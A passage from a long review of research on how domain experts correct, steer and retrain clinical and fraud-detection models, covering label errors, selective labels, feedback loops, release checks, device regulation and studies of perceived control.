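|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of age | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Total log odds | −1.5 | −1.8 | −1.5 |
| Predicted risk of death | 18.2% | 14.2% | 18.2% |

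If the hospital admitted patients with a risk above 15%, the edit would change its decision on the 101-year-old from sending them home to admitting them. Predictions for patients under 100 would not change.

The team levelled the curve in the same way in the real model. In a sample of 5,000 patients, the edit affected 28, disproportionately women, and turned two correct predictions into false positives. Accuracy therefore fell by 0.04 percentage points, which would have counted as a failed attempt under the rules of the diabetes experiments.

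The physician may still have been right, because past outcomes also reflect past treatment. The same model predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma, probably because hospitals had treated them earlier and more intensively. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to admit, it might withhold the treatment that had kept asthmatic patients alive. The team set asthma's contribution to zero, which gives these patients an average risk. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the true risk without prompt treatment could be above average. This is hard to check, because the records describe patients who were treated.

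A second model predicted which of 26,564 children needed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The predicted risk fell when a child's breathing rate was more than 21 breaths a minute below normal for their age, and when blood pressure was very low. The physician flattened the risk curve in both ranges. Most of the lowest blood pressures were probably measurement errors, but the physician preferred a false alarm about a faulty reading to a missed case of sepsis.

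Even a simple edit involves choices of this kind. The command that makes a curve rise throughout looks for the smallest change that will do so, and gives more weight to stretches with more patients. Suppose the curve has values of 1.0, 0.7 and 1.2 for three successive ranges of temperature, with 30, 10 and 20 patients in them (invented). The software replaces the first two values with their weighted average:

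$$\frac{30 \times 1.0 + 10 \times 0.7}{40} = 0.925$$

This removes the dip but also lowers the predicted risk in the first range. A physician who mainly fears missed cases could extend the first value across the dip instead, so that no patient's predicted risk goes down.

The physician used this command on the breathing-rate curve, where the risk fluctuated at rates above normal. A straight line would have erased a plateau at rates common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who seldom need treatment for sepsis.

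These two accounts are case reports by the people who built the tool, and both physicians belonged to the research team. The sepsis physician had trained the model, and in the pneumonia session a machine-learning researcher made all the edits after discussing them with the physician. Neither account shows how a physician would manage alone with an unfamiliar model. Wang and colleagues expected a large hospital to use an adapted version of the sepsis model and planned to monitor it there, but their paper has no results from patients.

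The paper's other evidence comes from seven data scientists, who tried the tool on a model of loan repayment. They rated it 7 out of 7 for enjoyment and 6.1 for ease of use. Nobody tested whether their edits improved the model, and they disagreed about what to change. One curve showed that applicants with almost no debt were less likely to repay than applicants with a little. Five participants found this plausible, because people without debts may have no experience with loans, but two of the five raised the curve anyway. One of them did not want the model to penalize people for having no debt. Edits like these can make a model reflect its editor's values as well as their knowledge.

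### Refining the results for one case

An expert can also adjust only what the tool returns, without changing the data or the model. In an early study of this approach, *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) gave pathologists, physicians who diagnose disease from tissue samples, more control over an image search system called SMILY. The pathologist submits an image, and SMILY finds similar images from past patients along with their diagnoses. A neural network, a model with many layers of simple calculations, turns each image into 128 numbers that act as coordinates. The search returns the images whose coordinates are closest to those of the submitted image.

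Two images can be close for reasons that don't matter to the diagnosis, such as the amount of connective tissue. Pathologists therefore had three ways to refine a search. They could crop the image to the part that interested them, pick a few good results and ask for more like them, or move a slider for a medical concept such as "fused glands", which help to distinguish two grades of prostate cancer. To build a slider, the researchers used labelled images to find the direction in which the coordinates change as the concept becomes more prominent. Moving the slider shifts the search in that direction:

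$$q' = q + a \, V_c$$

Here *q* is the position of the original image, $V_c$ is the direction for concept *c*, *a* is the slider's setting, and *q′* is the position from which the system searches again. The neural network doesn't change. About 20 labelled images were enough to find a usable direction.

The researchers first tested whether the controls did what users intended. Pathologists rated from 1 to 7 how strongly a requested feature appeared in the results, without knowing which results came from a refined search.

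| Control | Rating without refinement | Rating with refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Crop to a region | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Pick examples | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Concept slider | 2.6 | 5.4 |

This is direct evidence of controllability, because it compares what the user asked for with what changed. It also showed that picking examples weakened the requested feature in 7% of cases, for instance when the chosen images had other features in common. In later use, the highest setting of the fused-glands slider returned some images of benign tissue with dots that merely looked similar.

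Twelve pathologists then assessed six prostate images on which earlier pathologists had disagreed, three with SMILY and three with an ordinary image search. They found SMILY's results more useful for diagnosis (4.7 against 3.7 out of 7) and said the work took less effort (2.8 against 3.3). They rated SMILY more capable, and all twelve preferred it. Their diagnoses were not significantly more accurate with SMILY. With only 72 assessments, the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction, so we don't know whether their greater trust in SMILY was justified.

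Language models are also difficult to correct because people normally control them with written instructions, and a small change of wording can alter many outputs at once. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, first watched 12 people try to correct a language model's scores by chat. Some didn't know how to phrase what they wanted, and some found that the model had rescored everything when they had meant to change only a few records. The researchers then built Attune, which scores written records and lets users correct the scores more predictably.

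Suppose a clinician wants to score descriptions of injured patients from 1 to 4, with 4 the most severe. Attune has a language model compare pairs of patients and state which is worse, or that they are equal. Other software then looks for the set of scores that contradicts as few of these comparisons as possible:

$$\min \sum_{i} w_i v_i$$

For each comparison *i*, $v_i$ is 1 if the scores contradict it and 0 if they don't. The weight $w_i$ is 2 for a tie and 1 otherwise. If the clinician drags a patient to a new score, the software treats that score as fixed and solves the problem again.

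In a hypothetical example, the language model judges patient A to be worse than B, and B worse than C. Scores of 4, 3 and 2 fit both judgements. If the clinician then lowers B to 2, both judgements still hold only if C moves to 1 and A stays above 2. Correcting B's score therefore changes C's, in a way the clinician could have predicted. Users can also edit scoring criteria and rules, set the overall distribution of scores, or describe a change in words and approve the software's plan before it takes effect.

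The researchers measured Attune's accuracy using corrections they supplied themselves, so the results don't show what experts would achieve with their own. On 86 simulated patients from a mass-casualty exercise, Attune's scores matched the clinicians' answers 60% of the time without steering and 86% of the time with a set of written rules. One correct example for each of the four scores raised the match rate only to 63%, a gain of two or three patients. Those four examples alone could explain the gain if the researchers included them in that figure.

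Eight domain experts then used Attune for 35 to 40 minutes each. Two worked in healthcare, one in law, three in education and two in the evaluation of AI systems. They rated how much control they felt over the scoring decisions at an average of 4.0 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The researchers recruited them through personal referrals, not at random. If the sample had been random, the average for all experts would probably lie between about 3.2 and 4.8.

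More importantly, everyone used the same tool, so the rating can't show that Attune increased anyone's sense of control. People who had written ordinary instructions for a language model might have answered 4.0 too. The rating also measures only perceived control, and the study did not report whether the experts' final scores were more accurate than the initial ones.

A study of this size is better at showing how people use a tool and where they get stuck. One participant, an emergency surgeon, added a guideline giving the lowest priority to patients who are unlikely to survive. The surgeon also wanted rules that depended on circumstances, because altered consciousness matters more after an alcohol overdose than after an injury. Several participants wanted to change the definition of a criterion, and some resorted to deleting it and adding a new one. Three objected to setting a distribution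 of scores in sensitive fields such as triage, where the number of severe cases has to depend on the actual patients.

### Rules and thresholds in fraud departments

Fraud departments traditionally relied on written rules, and some now combine them with a model. *ARMS* (2020) describes a setup in which the model scores a transaction and a list of rules then determines whether the system accepts it, declines it or alerts an analyst. One rule might accept every transaction with a fraud score below 0.5, and another might raise an alert for any amount above a certain limit. If rules conflict, the one with the highest priority applies.

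The department can switch a rule on or off without retraining the model. A new rule doesn't change the model's scores, but it applies to every later transaction that meets its conditions, so it has a much broader effect than an override. A rule that refers to the score also sets a threshold, so analysts who write such rules decide which scores lead to a review.

A sensible-looking rule can lose money. Suppose an analyst at the online merchant wants to decline every order from an account less than a week old that ships to a new address. 400 past orders of $100 each match this description, and 60 were fraudulent (the numbers are invented). By the cost estimates Amarasinghe and colleagues used, declining them all would save 60 × $300 = $18,000 but cost 340 × $80 = $27,200. The rule would work better as an alert, so that analysts could look for the 60 frauds among the 400 orders. If an existing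 rule already declines 50 of those frauds, the new one can stop only ten more.

ARMS automates this kind of calculation. It estimates what each expert-written rule contributes and searches for the best combination of rules to keep active, using costs that the user defines. *Selection-Aware Certification of Client-Constrained Fraud Rule Portfolios Under Synthetic Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the developers of ARMS tested it on synthetic data and with two real clients.

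Other software writes the rules as well. *RIFF* (Martins, Bravo and colleagues, 2024) extracts short sets of rules from decision trees while keeping false alerts rare. Its rules outperformed rules that experts had tuned by hand. Most of the researchers worked for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Tests on past transactions also can't measure the benefit of an expert anticipating a scheme that criminals have not yet tried.

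None of these papers tested how well fraud analysts steer a system. A single query of one preprint server also found no user study in which analysts changed rules or thresholds used alongside a model, but such studies may well exist. The closest result was *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019), in which four analysts at Rabobank, a Dutch bank, tried a screen that compared an alert with similar cases. They rated its usefulness 5.6 out of 7, but the test concerned explanations of alerts, not control over the rules behind them.

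### Direct editing or automated correction

Software is good at finding faults that are visible in the data, such as duplicate records, extreme values or redundant rules, because it can check thousands of combinations. But a program trained only on past records can't learn that asthmatic patients survived because of their treatment, or that a hospital would accept more false alarms to avoid missing a child with sepsis. Experts have to supply that knowledge, and direct editing lets them do so without having to find a label or feature that expresses it.

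The evidence for this advantage is incomplete. The diabetes studies measured gains, but didn't establish that medical knowledge produced them. The physicians who edited the pneumonia and sepsis models used medical knowledge, but nobody has reported whether patients benefited. A better experiment would give the same tool to physicians and to people without medical training, then test both groups' models on patients from another hospital.

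*RIFF* is evidence for automation, at least when a department has many labelled cases and wants a model that performs well on similar ones. The manual group did better in the 2025 study by Bhattacharya and colleagues, but the two comparisons involved different tasks, so the results don't conflict. That study's automated screen applied a short list of standard repairs, whereas *RIFF* searches for the best-performing rules.

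How much time direct editing takes depends on what the expert edits. Four people took part in the pneumonia session. If it lasted an hour (an invented figure), they spent four hours in total, or about one second for each of the 14,199 patients in the dataset. Refining an output takes time in every case. With SMILY, each slider adjustment took a median of 15 seconds, and each round of picking examples took 86 seconds. That may be acceptable for a difficult biopsy, but the merchant's analysts spent only 51 seconds on an entire transaction. Fraud analysts could more realistically write or revise rules between cases.

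Editing data or curves also demands more skill, because a mistake affects every later patient. Six of the ten interviewees who saw only explanations of the model in *EXMOS* worried that a wrong change to the data would lead to poor predictions. Some suggested that nurses make changes as a group, or propose them to a panel of nurses and doctors for approval. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend such approval and an easy way to return to an earlier version. GAM Changer already keeps a history of edits and makes users confirm each one before saving the model.

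Software can do some of the experts' work. One of the data scientists who tried GAM Changer already had software that smoothed every curve and forced it to rise or fall steadily. In the sepsis model, such software could have found the suspicious dips much faster than a physician, but it might also have smoothed away the plateau that the physician wanted to keep. It would be safer for the software to list the irregularities, calculate how many patients each repair would affect, and let the physician decide which to repair.

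## When an expert's correction is wrong or misleading

An expert's correction helps only if it is right and the cases the expert reviewed resemble those the model will score next. Experts make mistakes, and even accurate experts review only the cases that reach them. In hospitals, treatment given after a warning can also change the outcome that developers later use as a label.

### Wrong labels

In the invented example, a bank's model raises 1,000 alerts, of which 140 are for real frauds. If the analysts judge 90% of the frauds and 90% of the legitimate transactions correctly, they mark 126 of the 140 frauds as fraud, but also 86 of the 860 legitimate transactions. Of the 212 transactions marked as fraud, only 126 (59%) really are. The share is below 90% because there are about six times as many legitimate transactions as frauds, so a 10% error rate on them produces many false fraud labels.

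Retraining on these labels distorts the model's scores in a predictable way. If *r* is the true share of fraud in a group of similar transactions, the share that analysts mark as fraud is

$$0.9r + 0.1(1 - r) = 0.1 + 0.8r$$

A group with no fraud appears to contain 10% fraud, and a group with 60% appears to contain 58%. With enough labels, the model still ranks the groups in the right order, so a bank that only reviews its riskiest transactions loses little.

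A fixed threshold is more vulnerable. By the online merchant's cost estimates, blocking an order saves money when the chance of fraud exceeds about 21%. Only 14% of the alerts are actually fraud, but 21.2% are labeled as fraud. If the alerts were all similar $100 orders, a system trained on these labels would block every one. This would prevent $42,000 in fraud losses but cost $68,800 in lost business.

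A department that knows its analysts' error rates can reverse the formula: (0.212 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.14. It can estimate those rates by mixing old cases with known outcomes into the analysts' work. It can also pay for more reviews. The table assumes that analysts make mistakes independently and take 51 seconds per review.

| Method | Marked as fraud | Really fraud | Precision of the labels | Hours |
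|---|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst reviews each alert | 212 | 126 | 59% | 14 |
| Another analyst must confirm each fraud label | 122 | 113 | 93% | 17 |
| Two analysts review each alert, and a third settles disagreements | 160 | 136 | 85% | 31 |

Confirming only the fraud labels is cheap, but it leaves 27 real frauds with the label "legitimate". Full double review leaves only four.

Developers can also give more weight to labels from more reliable people. If an analyst who is right 99% of the time disagrees with one who is right 90% of the time, the first is 11 times as likely to be right as the second.

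None of this helps when analysts share a mistaken belief, such as that every large payroll run is money laundering. Two analysts who are each right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent, would disagree on 18% of alerts. If a bank's analysts disagree much less often, they may be more accurate, or they may be making the same mistakes.

Human labels can still improve a model. *Enhancing Financial Fraud Detection with Human-in-the-Loop Feedback and Feedback Propagation* (2024) measured the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random fraud above a random legitimate transaction. Adding human annotations to the training data raised the AUC by an average of 7.24% on one dataset and 5.32% on another. Spreading the annotations to other transactions added about 2% more, but a wrong annotation would spread in the same way.

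### Frauds that raised no alert

The bank's other 60 frauds raised no alert, so the analysts never saw them. This is the problem of selective labels, where a department knows the true outcome only for cases that an earlier decision caused someone to check. If developers treat every unreviewed transaction as legitimate, they train the next model on 60 mislabeled frauds. If they leave those transactions out, the model appears to have a recall of 100% instead of its real 70%, because it flagged every fraud in the remaining data. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues therefore trust a "not fraudulent" label less than a confirmed fraud.

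Selecting which cases to investigate can even prevent a model from learning how much each feature matters. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that always investigates the claim with the highest predicted chance of fraud. Each claim had two features with values between 0 and 1, and the true weight of each feature was 1. The insurer initially estimated the weights as 2 and 1, and then always chose claims with both features at 1. The results for such claims depend only on the sum of the two weights, so weights of 1.5 and 0.5 would fit them as well as the true ones.

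After 1,000 investigations, the estimates had settled on wrong values, but they settled on the true ones when the insurer picked claims at random, with riskier claims more likely to be picked. Revelas and colleagues did not prove that this method always works and tested it only in simulations.

### Labels that arrive late

Cardholders report some of the frauds that a bank's staff miss. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) studies how these reports combine with experts' labels. In the system it describes, investigators phone the holders of the riskiest cards and quickly label those transactions. Other labels arrive later, when a cardholder disputes a payment or when a payment has gone undisputed long enough for the company to assume it was genuine. The current model therefore determines which transactions are labelled promptly, and those labels help to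 train later models. The researchers call this the alert-feedback interaction.

They replayed nearly 55 million transactions from 2014 and 2015, assuming that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived after a week.

| Labels used for training | Precision of alerts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' labels only | 73% | 0.87 |
| Late labels only | 57% | 0.94 |
| Both, in one model | 61% | 0.91 |
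| Both, in separate models with averaged scores | 77% | 0.94 |

When a single model is trained on all the labels, investigators' few labels have little effect because the labels that arrive late far outnumber them. Training a separate model on the investigators' labels gives them half the influence on the final score. That model produces precise alerts but ranks ordinary transactions poorly, because it was trained mostly on suspicious ones.

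The researchers also tried importance weighting, a standard remedy for unrepresentative data that gives less weight to the kinds of case that are more likely to be selected. It lowered the precision of the investigators' model from 73% to 68%. The transactions most likely to be fraudulent were also the most likely to be selected, so they received the least weight.

This is good evidence that experts' labels can improve a model, but the replay used recorded outcomes as the investigators' answers, so the simulated investigators made no mistakes of their own.

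Late labels can also make a correct alert look false. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a check on 20 accounts that a detection method had flagged. The platform had deactivated all 20, many because of later fraud cases. The accounts were not on the list of known fraudsters on the day of the alert because enforcement was slow. An analyst who dismissed the alerts that day for lack of a confirmed fraud would have added wrong labels to the training data.

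### Reviewing transactions the model did not flag

A department can look for missed frauds by reviewing a random sample of transactions that raised no alert, but this is slow. In the invented example, 60 of the 99,000 unflagged transactions are fraudulent, or one in 1,650. At 51 seconds per transaction, analysts would need about 23 hours to find one fraud, compared with about six minutes among the alerts.

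Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, tested whether it helps to check some random transactions instead of only the riskiest. They used 12 million real card transactions over 60 days and allowed 100 checks a day. Using five of those checks on random transactions gave significantly worse results than using all 100 on the riskiest. Adding 1,000 random unchecked transactions a day to the training data and assuming they were legitimate worked better, improving alert precision by 5.84%. About 0.2% of transactions were fraudulent, so the assumption would be wrong for about two in every 1,000.

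These findings seem to contradict the insurance simulation, but the settings differ. Real high-risk transactions vary, whereas the simulated insurer kept investigating the same kind of claim. Cardholders also have a reason to report missed fraud, while a customer who successfully exaggerates a claim will not report it. Random reviews are therefore probably more valuable for insurance claims than for card transactions. They may also have benefits that a 60-day test would miss, such as finding a new scheme that the model never flags.

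Random reviews have another use, which is to check whether the department can safely leave a decision to the model. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes automating a range of scores only when recent random audits support it. The audits give an upper estimate of the error rate, *u*. Because the labels arrive late, the department adds an allowance for how much the rate could have changed since. It automates the decision only if

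$$u + L \times \text{average age of the labels} \le \text{highest acceptable error rate}$$

Here *L* is the fastest increase in the error rate that the department considers possible. As an invented example, suppose *u* is 0.3%, *L* is 0.01 percentage points a day and the limit is 0.5%. If the labels are 10 days old on average, the total is 0.4%, so the model may decide the cases. At 30 days the total is 0.6%, and the cases stay with analysts.

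The department has to choose *L* by judgement. Deng proves that no one can guarantee today's error rate from past labels alone, because a fraud scheme that started today doesn't appear in them.

Simulated audits on three datasets supported automating between 67% and 84% of decisions when *L* was zero. On one dataset, the method automated 81% of decisions, but staff still had to review 43% of all events because the audits also required their review. With too few audits, the department has to wait longer before it can automate anything.

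### Warnings that prevent the harm they predict

Even a complete and accurate hospital record can mislead. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* explains that when a model prompts effective treatment, some of the events it predicted no longer happen, so its predictions may stop matching the outcomes.

Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with certain readings would deteriorate without extra care (the numbers are invented). The model alerts staff to all 100, and prompt treatment prevents half of the 40 cases, so the record contains only 20. A model retrained on this record would estimate such patients' risk at 20%. If the alert threshold were 30%, it would not alert staff to them, and 40 of every 100 would deteriorate instead of 20.

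Physicians' corrections could speed this up. A physician reviewing the 80 patients who stayed well might mark all 80 alerts as false, even though 20 of them had led to successful treatment.

Acting on a prediction can also make it look correct. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, for whom a model predicts a 9% chance of survival. Because this is below 10%, doctors do not offer a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, and the patient dies, which appears to confirm the prediction. Retraining on such deaths further lowers the predicted survival of similar patients, even if the machine would have saved some of them.

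Double review can't solve either problem, because the recorded outcomes are correct. The paper on intensive care recommends explicitly accounting for treatment policies when developing and validating a model. Developers could record what staff did after each alert and estimate the risk without that treatment. This is difficult if staff treat nearly everyone the model flags, because there are few untreated patients to compare them with. Data from a silent trial like CHARTwatch's avoid the problem, but they become outdated.

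The wording of a request for corrections matters too. It is better to ask a physician "Was this patient at high risk when the alert came?" than "Did this patient deteriorate?", although a physician who knows the outcome may find the first question hard to answer fairly.

### What happens when models are retrained

Retraining on new records can modestly improve a model that predicts hospital admissions. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017, then simulated its use over the following six years. The average AUC was 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months, and 0.892 with retraining every three months, so retraining more often than every six months brought no further benefit. Because this was a simulation, the model's outputs couldn't affect anyone's treatment.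 The retraining also used hospital records rather than experts' corrections.

The card-fraud experiments come closer to testing what experts contribute. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues ran a test in which late labels arrived after 15 days. Of the cards that a never-updated model selected for checking, 23% were fraudulent. Updating the model on late labels alone raised this to 24%. The version that averaged in a separate model trained on investigators' labels reached 38%.

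Hospitals often have no plan for updating their models, according to *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review of models in use. Another review, *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, warns against building a new model from a small dataset, because it may overfit, learning accidental patterns in the data and then performing badly on other data. A hospital with a few hundred corrections should usually adjust its existing model instead of building a new one.

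### Experts who reinforce the model's mistakes

Showing experts the data or the model can make overfitting worse. For example, a model may pick up an accidental pattern and list the feature behind it as important. If an expert finds this plausible and confirms it, software that treats the confirmation as independent evidence counts the same pattern twice.

Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) measured this effect in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*. Their model learned from only 500 reviews of kitchen products to predict star ratings from the words in a review. They asked 48 university students and researchers how likely each of 70 words was to be relevant, and analysed the answers of 45. Participants answered using sliders, which started at zero for 23 of them and at the model's own estimates for the other 22.

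The starting position influenced the answers. The model gave the word "heavy" a 20% chance of being relevant. People who saw this estimate answered 36% on average, while those who didn't answered 52%.

The researchers' correction assumes that people combine the model's estimate with their own knowledge according to the rules of probability. Odds make the calculation simple:

$$\text{evidence from the person} = \frac{\text{odds in the person's answer}}{\text{odds the model showed}}$$

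In an invented example, the model shows 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and the person answers 90%, or 9 to 1. The person's own knowledge contributed a factor of 9 / 4 = 2.25. Software that treated the answer as independent evidence would multiply 4 by 9 and get 36 to 1, or 97%. Multiplying 4 by 2.25 gives 9 to 1, which is what the person meant. If the person leaves the slider at 80%, the factor is 1 and the estimate stays the same.

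Among people who saw the model's estimates, uncorrected feedback reduced the average squared error on new reviews from 1.835 to 1.744. Correcting for double counting reduced it further to 1.705 and improved the predictions for all 22 people. Daee and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't always reason as consistently as the correction assumes. Their participants were not domain experts making high-stakes decisions, so the size of the effect may differ for physicians or fraud analysts.

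The merchant's analysts normally see the model's score when they decide, so their labels may partly repeat it. A department could collect some labels before showing the score. Daee and colleagues add that if users adjust a model according to its results on a test set, the test set in effect becomes more training data. Participants in the *EXMOS* diabetes experiment adjusted a model in this way.

### Disagreement, bias and misuse

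Experts can disagree even when none of them has made a careless mistake. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues note that different investigators write different scoring rules. Further investigation can settle some disagreements, such as whether a cardholder made a payment, but not how many false alarms are acceptable, because that depends on what the department values. If a manager doesn't decide that openly, the model will reflect the preferences of whoever submits the most corrections.

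If two physicians call a patient high-risk and a third disagrees, developers can train the model on the majority's answer or use two-thirds as the label. Using the majority's answer is simpler, but it discards the third opinion, which might come from the only specialist. Giving each physician a personal version of the model would preserve each physician's judgement, but a patient's score would depend on who was on duty, and each version would have fewer corrections to learn from.

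Bias is more harmful than random error because it pushes the labels in one direction. Suppose, using invented figures, that 14% of alerts are truly fraud in each of two customer groups, and analysts recognise 90% of the frauds in both. They wrongly mark 5% of legitimate transactions as fraud in group A but 15% in group B. The labelled fraud rate is then 16.9% for A and 25.5% for B. With the merchant's threshold of 21%, a system retrained on these labels would block orders from B but not from A. Comparing each group's labels with later evidence, such as confirmed disputes, might correct this, but adding a second reviewer with the same prejudice would not.

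A dishonest expert could exploit the same process. In the earlier retraining example, 37 labels of "legitimate" were enough to make the system approve a whole group of purchases automatically. An analyst working with criminals could approve 37 of their purchases so that the system would approve many more without review. If a company counts undisputed payments as genuine, criminals might not need an analyst, because they could make many harmless payments that resemble a fraud they plan to commit later. Departments can limit how much one person's labels change the model and have someone else recheck a random sample of those labels.

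### Checks before and after release

The basic protection against a wrong correction is a held-out test, which compares the old and new models on cases kept out of training. The test set has to be large. If it contains 200 frauds and the model finds 70% of them, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so the test could easily miss a small decline. Developers should also check groups of cases separately, because a correction can improve the average while harming a few patients or customers.

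A held-out test also needs better labels than the training data, or both will contain the same mistakes. In one task from *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on simulated company data, an agent must find couriers who steal orders. The language model GPT-6 Astra followed its instructions and used the company's past decisions as labels. The model it built reached an AUC of 0.932 on later cases. But those decisions were reliable in only one direction, so the high score showed that the model agreed with the company's history, not that it could find thieves.

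Before developers release a new version of a model, a panel of experts can review the cases whose outputs would change most. Developers can also run the new version alongside the old one for a while without showing staff its outputs. Versioning means keeping a copy of each released model, its training data, and a record of who made each correction and why. If something goes wrong, the department can return to the previous version (a rollback). A rollback can't reverse decisions staff have already made, and developers must also find and remove any bad labels collected while the faulty version was in use.

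These checks take time. Suppose a new scheme produces ten $100 frauds a day (again, invented figures). By the merchant's estimates, each fraud costs $300, so the fraud during a week of checks before release would cost $21,000. In the meantime, an analyst could write a temporary rule that sends matching transactions to review.

Checks on corrections also reduce each expert's control. A panel may reject an analyst's correction, or other people's labels may outweigh it, which makes the tool less controllable for that analyst under the working definition. The department as a whole may gain control, because it can detect and undo changes that nobody intended. It can preserve some of the analyst's control by still letting them override individual outputs and by explaining what happened to each correction.

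### Rules on updating medical devices

Medical-device law can make some of these checks compulsory. In the United States, a manufacturer may need new clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it significantly changes a device's software. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the agency asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, how they will develop and test them, and the risks and benefits. Once the plan is authorised, manufacturers can make those changes without a new submission.

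For example, a plan could allow retraining every three months on panel-approved corrections, as long as recall on a fixed test set doesn't fall. The FDA's guidance also allows plans for automatic updates and for changes that apply only at certain hospitals, so the law doesn't rule out local learning. But a plan must specify changes and tests in advance, so it would be hard to cover an unforeseen edit, such as a physician redrawing a risk curve during a shift.

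Similarly, manufacturers in the EU may need approval from the body that certified a device before making changes that could affect its safety or performance, in addition to any duties under the AI Act. Hospitals that build tools only for their own use can avoid many of the medical-device requirements if they meet certain conditions, which may give them more freedom to retrain. They still have to ensure that the tool is safe and performs as intended.

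Besides overrides, these restrictions still allow live controls that the manufacturer designed and tested as part of the device. A manufacturer could test the full range of a slider like SMILY's before release, which it can't do for every correction a physician might think of later.

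## Feeling in control and being in control

People generally say they want control over AI systems. Drzyzga (2026), in *Human and Artificial Intelligence*, asked 179 students in online degree programmes to rate six statements about control from 1 to 5. Five of the statements had a median rating of 4, including those about influencing a result directly, adding missing information and undoing a settings change. But the students had no particular system to try, so their answers can't show how people react once they have a control, or whether they would notice if it did nothing. Experiments can test both, because researchers can vary what a control does separately from what they tell people about it.

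### Small adjustments to a forecast

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would use an imperfect model more if they could change its forecasts. Participants predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test from nine facts about each student. A statistical model made the same predictions, and the researchers told participants that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus.

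The first study tested 288 people in a university laboratory. Before making 20 forecasts, most had to choose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount.

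The second study, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

People wanted some control but hardly cared how much. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can't reduce the average error by more than 2 percentiles, yet it attracted almost as many people as an adjustment five times as large. On the online merchant's scale of 0 to 1,000, 2 percentiles would be equivalent to 20 points, so an analyst could move a score of 590 to anything from 570 to 610, and the purchase would still be in the review band.

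In both studies, participants who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts, mainly because more of them used it. The third study, with 818 people online, separated the effect of adjusting the model from the effect of choosing to use it by assigning everyone a method for the first ten forecasts. People who could adjust the model were more satisfied than people who had to accept its forecasts, and limiting their adjustments to 10 percentiles made no significant difference to their satisfaction. However, their forecasts were no better, and those who adjusted freely made significantly larger errors than the model alone.

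Participants then saw how far off they had been and chose a method for ten more forecasts. The average error was 24.5 percentiles for people who relied on their own forecasts, 20.3 for those who adjusted the model's freely, 18.2 for those who left the model's unchanged and 17.9 for those who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles. People picked their own method, so these groups may have differed in other ways. But the researchers had randomly decided who was offered limited adjustment and who was offered free adjustment, and those offered the limited kind did better.

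Whether control improves accuracy overall depends on how many more people use the model and how much their adjustments harm it. Let *h* be the average error of people's own forecasts, *m* the model's, and *a* the model's after adjustment. If a share *s* of people use the model when they can't adjust it, and a share *t* when they can, control reduces the average error when

$$t\,(h - a) > s\,(h - m)$$

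With the second study's shares of 47% and 70% (the average of its three adjustment groups) and the third study's errors of 24.5 and 18.2, *a* must stay below about 20.3. Adjustments could therefore add about two percentiles to the model's error before the benefit disappeared. If people forecast better than the model, attracting more of them to it increases the average error unless their adjustments make up the difference.

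### Corrections that changed nothing

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) found that giving people a way to correct a system can make them trust it less. The researchers showed 153 paid online workers three rounds of 30 photographs in which a program had supposedly drawn a box around every human face. One group corrected the mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing missing ones. The researchers told this group the system would learn from the corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly did so. The other group only marked each photograph as right or wrong, and believed their answers would go to the researchers.

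In fact, the researchers had drawn the boxes by hand, and the corrections changed nothing. They had decided in advance whether accuracy would rise from 70% to 90%, stay at 80% or fall from 90% to 70%. Every participant saw 18 incorrectly boxed photographs in total.

The group that made corrections gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and trusted it less, whether its accuracy then rose or fell. The researchers had expected people to trust the system more if it improved after their corrections and less if it didn't. They measured trust by agreement with three statements, such as "The system performs reliably". The effect was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust.

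People who made corrections and saw accuracy rise were also more convinced that the system was using their input correctly than people who saw it stay level. They seem to have believed that their corrections caused the improvement, which the researchers had scripted. However, the experiment can't show what lowered trust, because the two groups did different work and had different beliefs about what would happen to their answers.

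### Tasks with and without one right answer

In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) tried to separate these causes, then asked whether the result depends on the task having one correct answer. In all three experiments, the system was right 80% of the time in every round and never learned.

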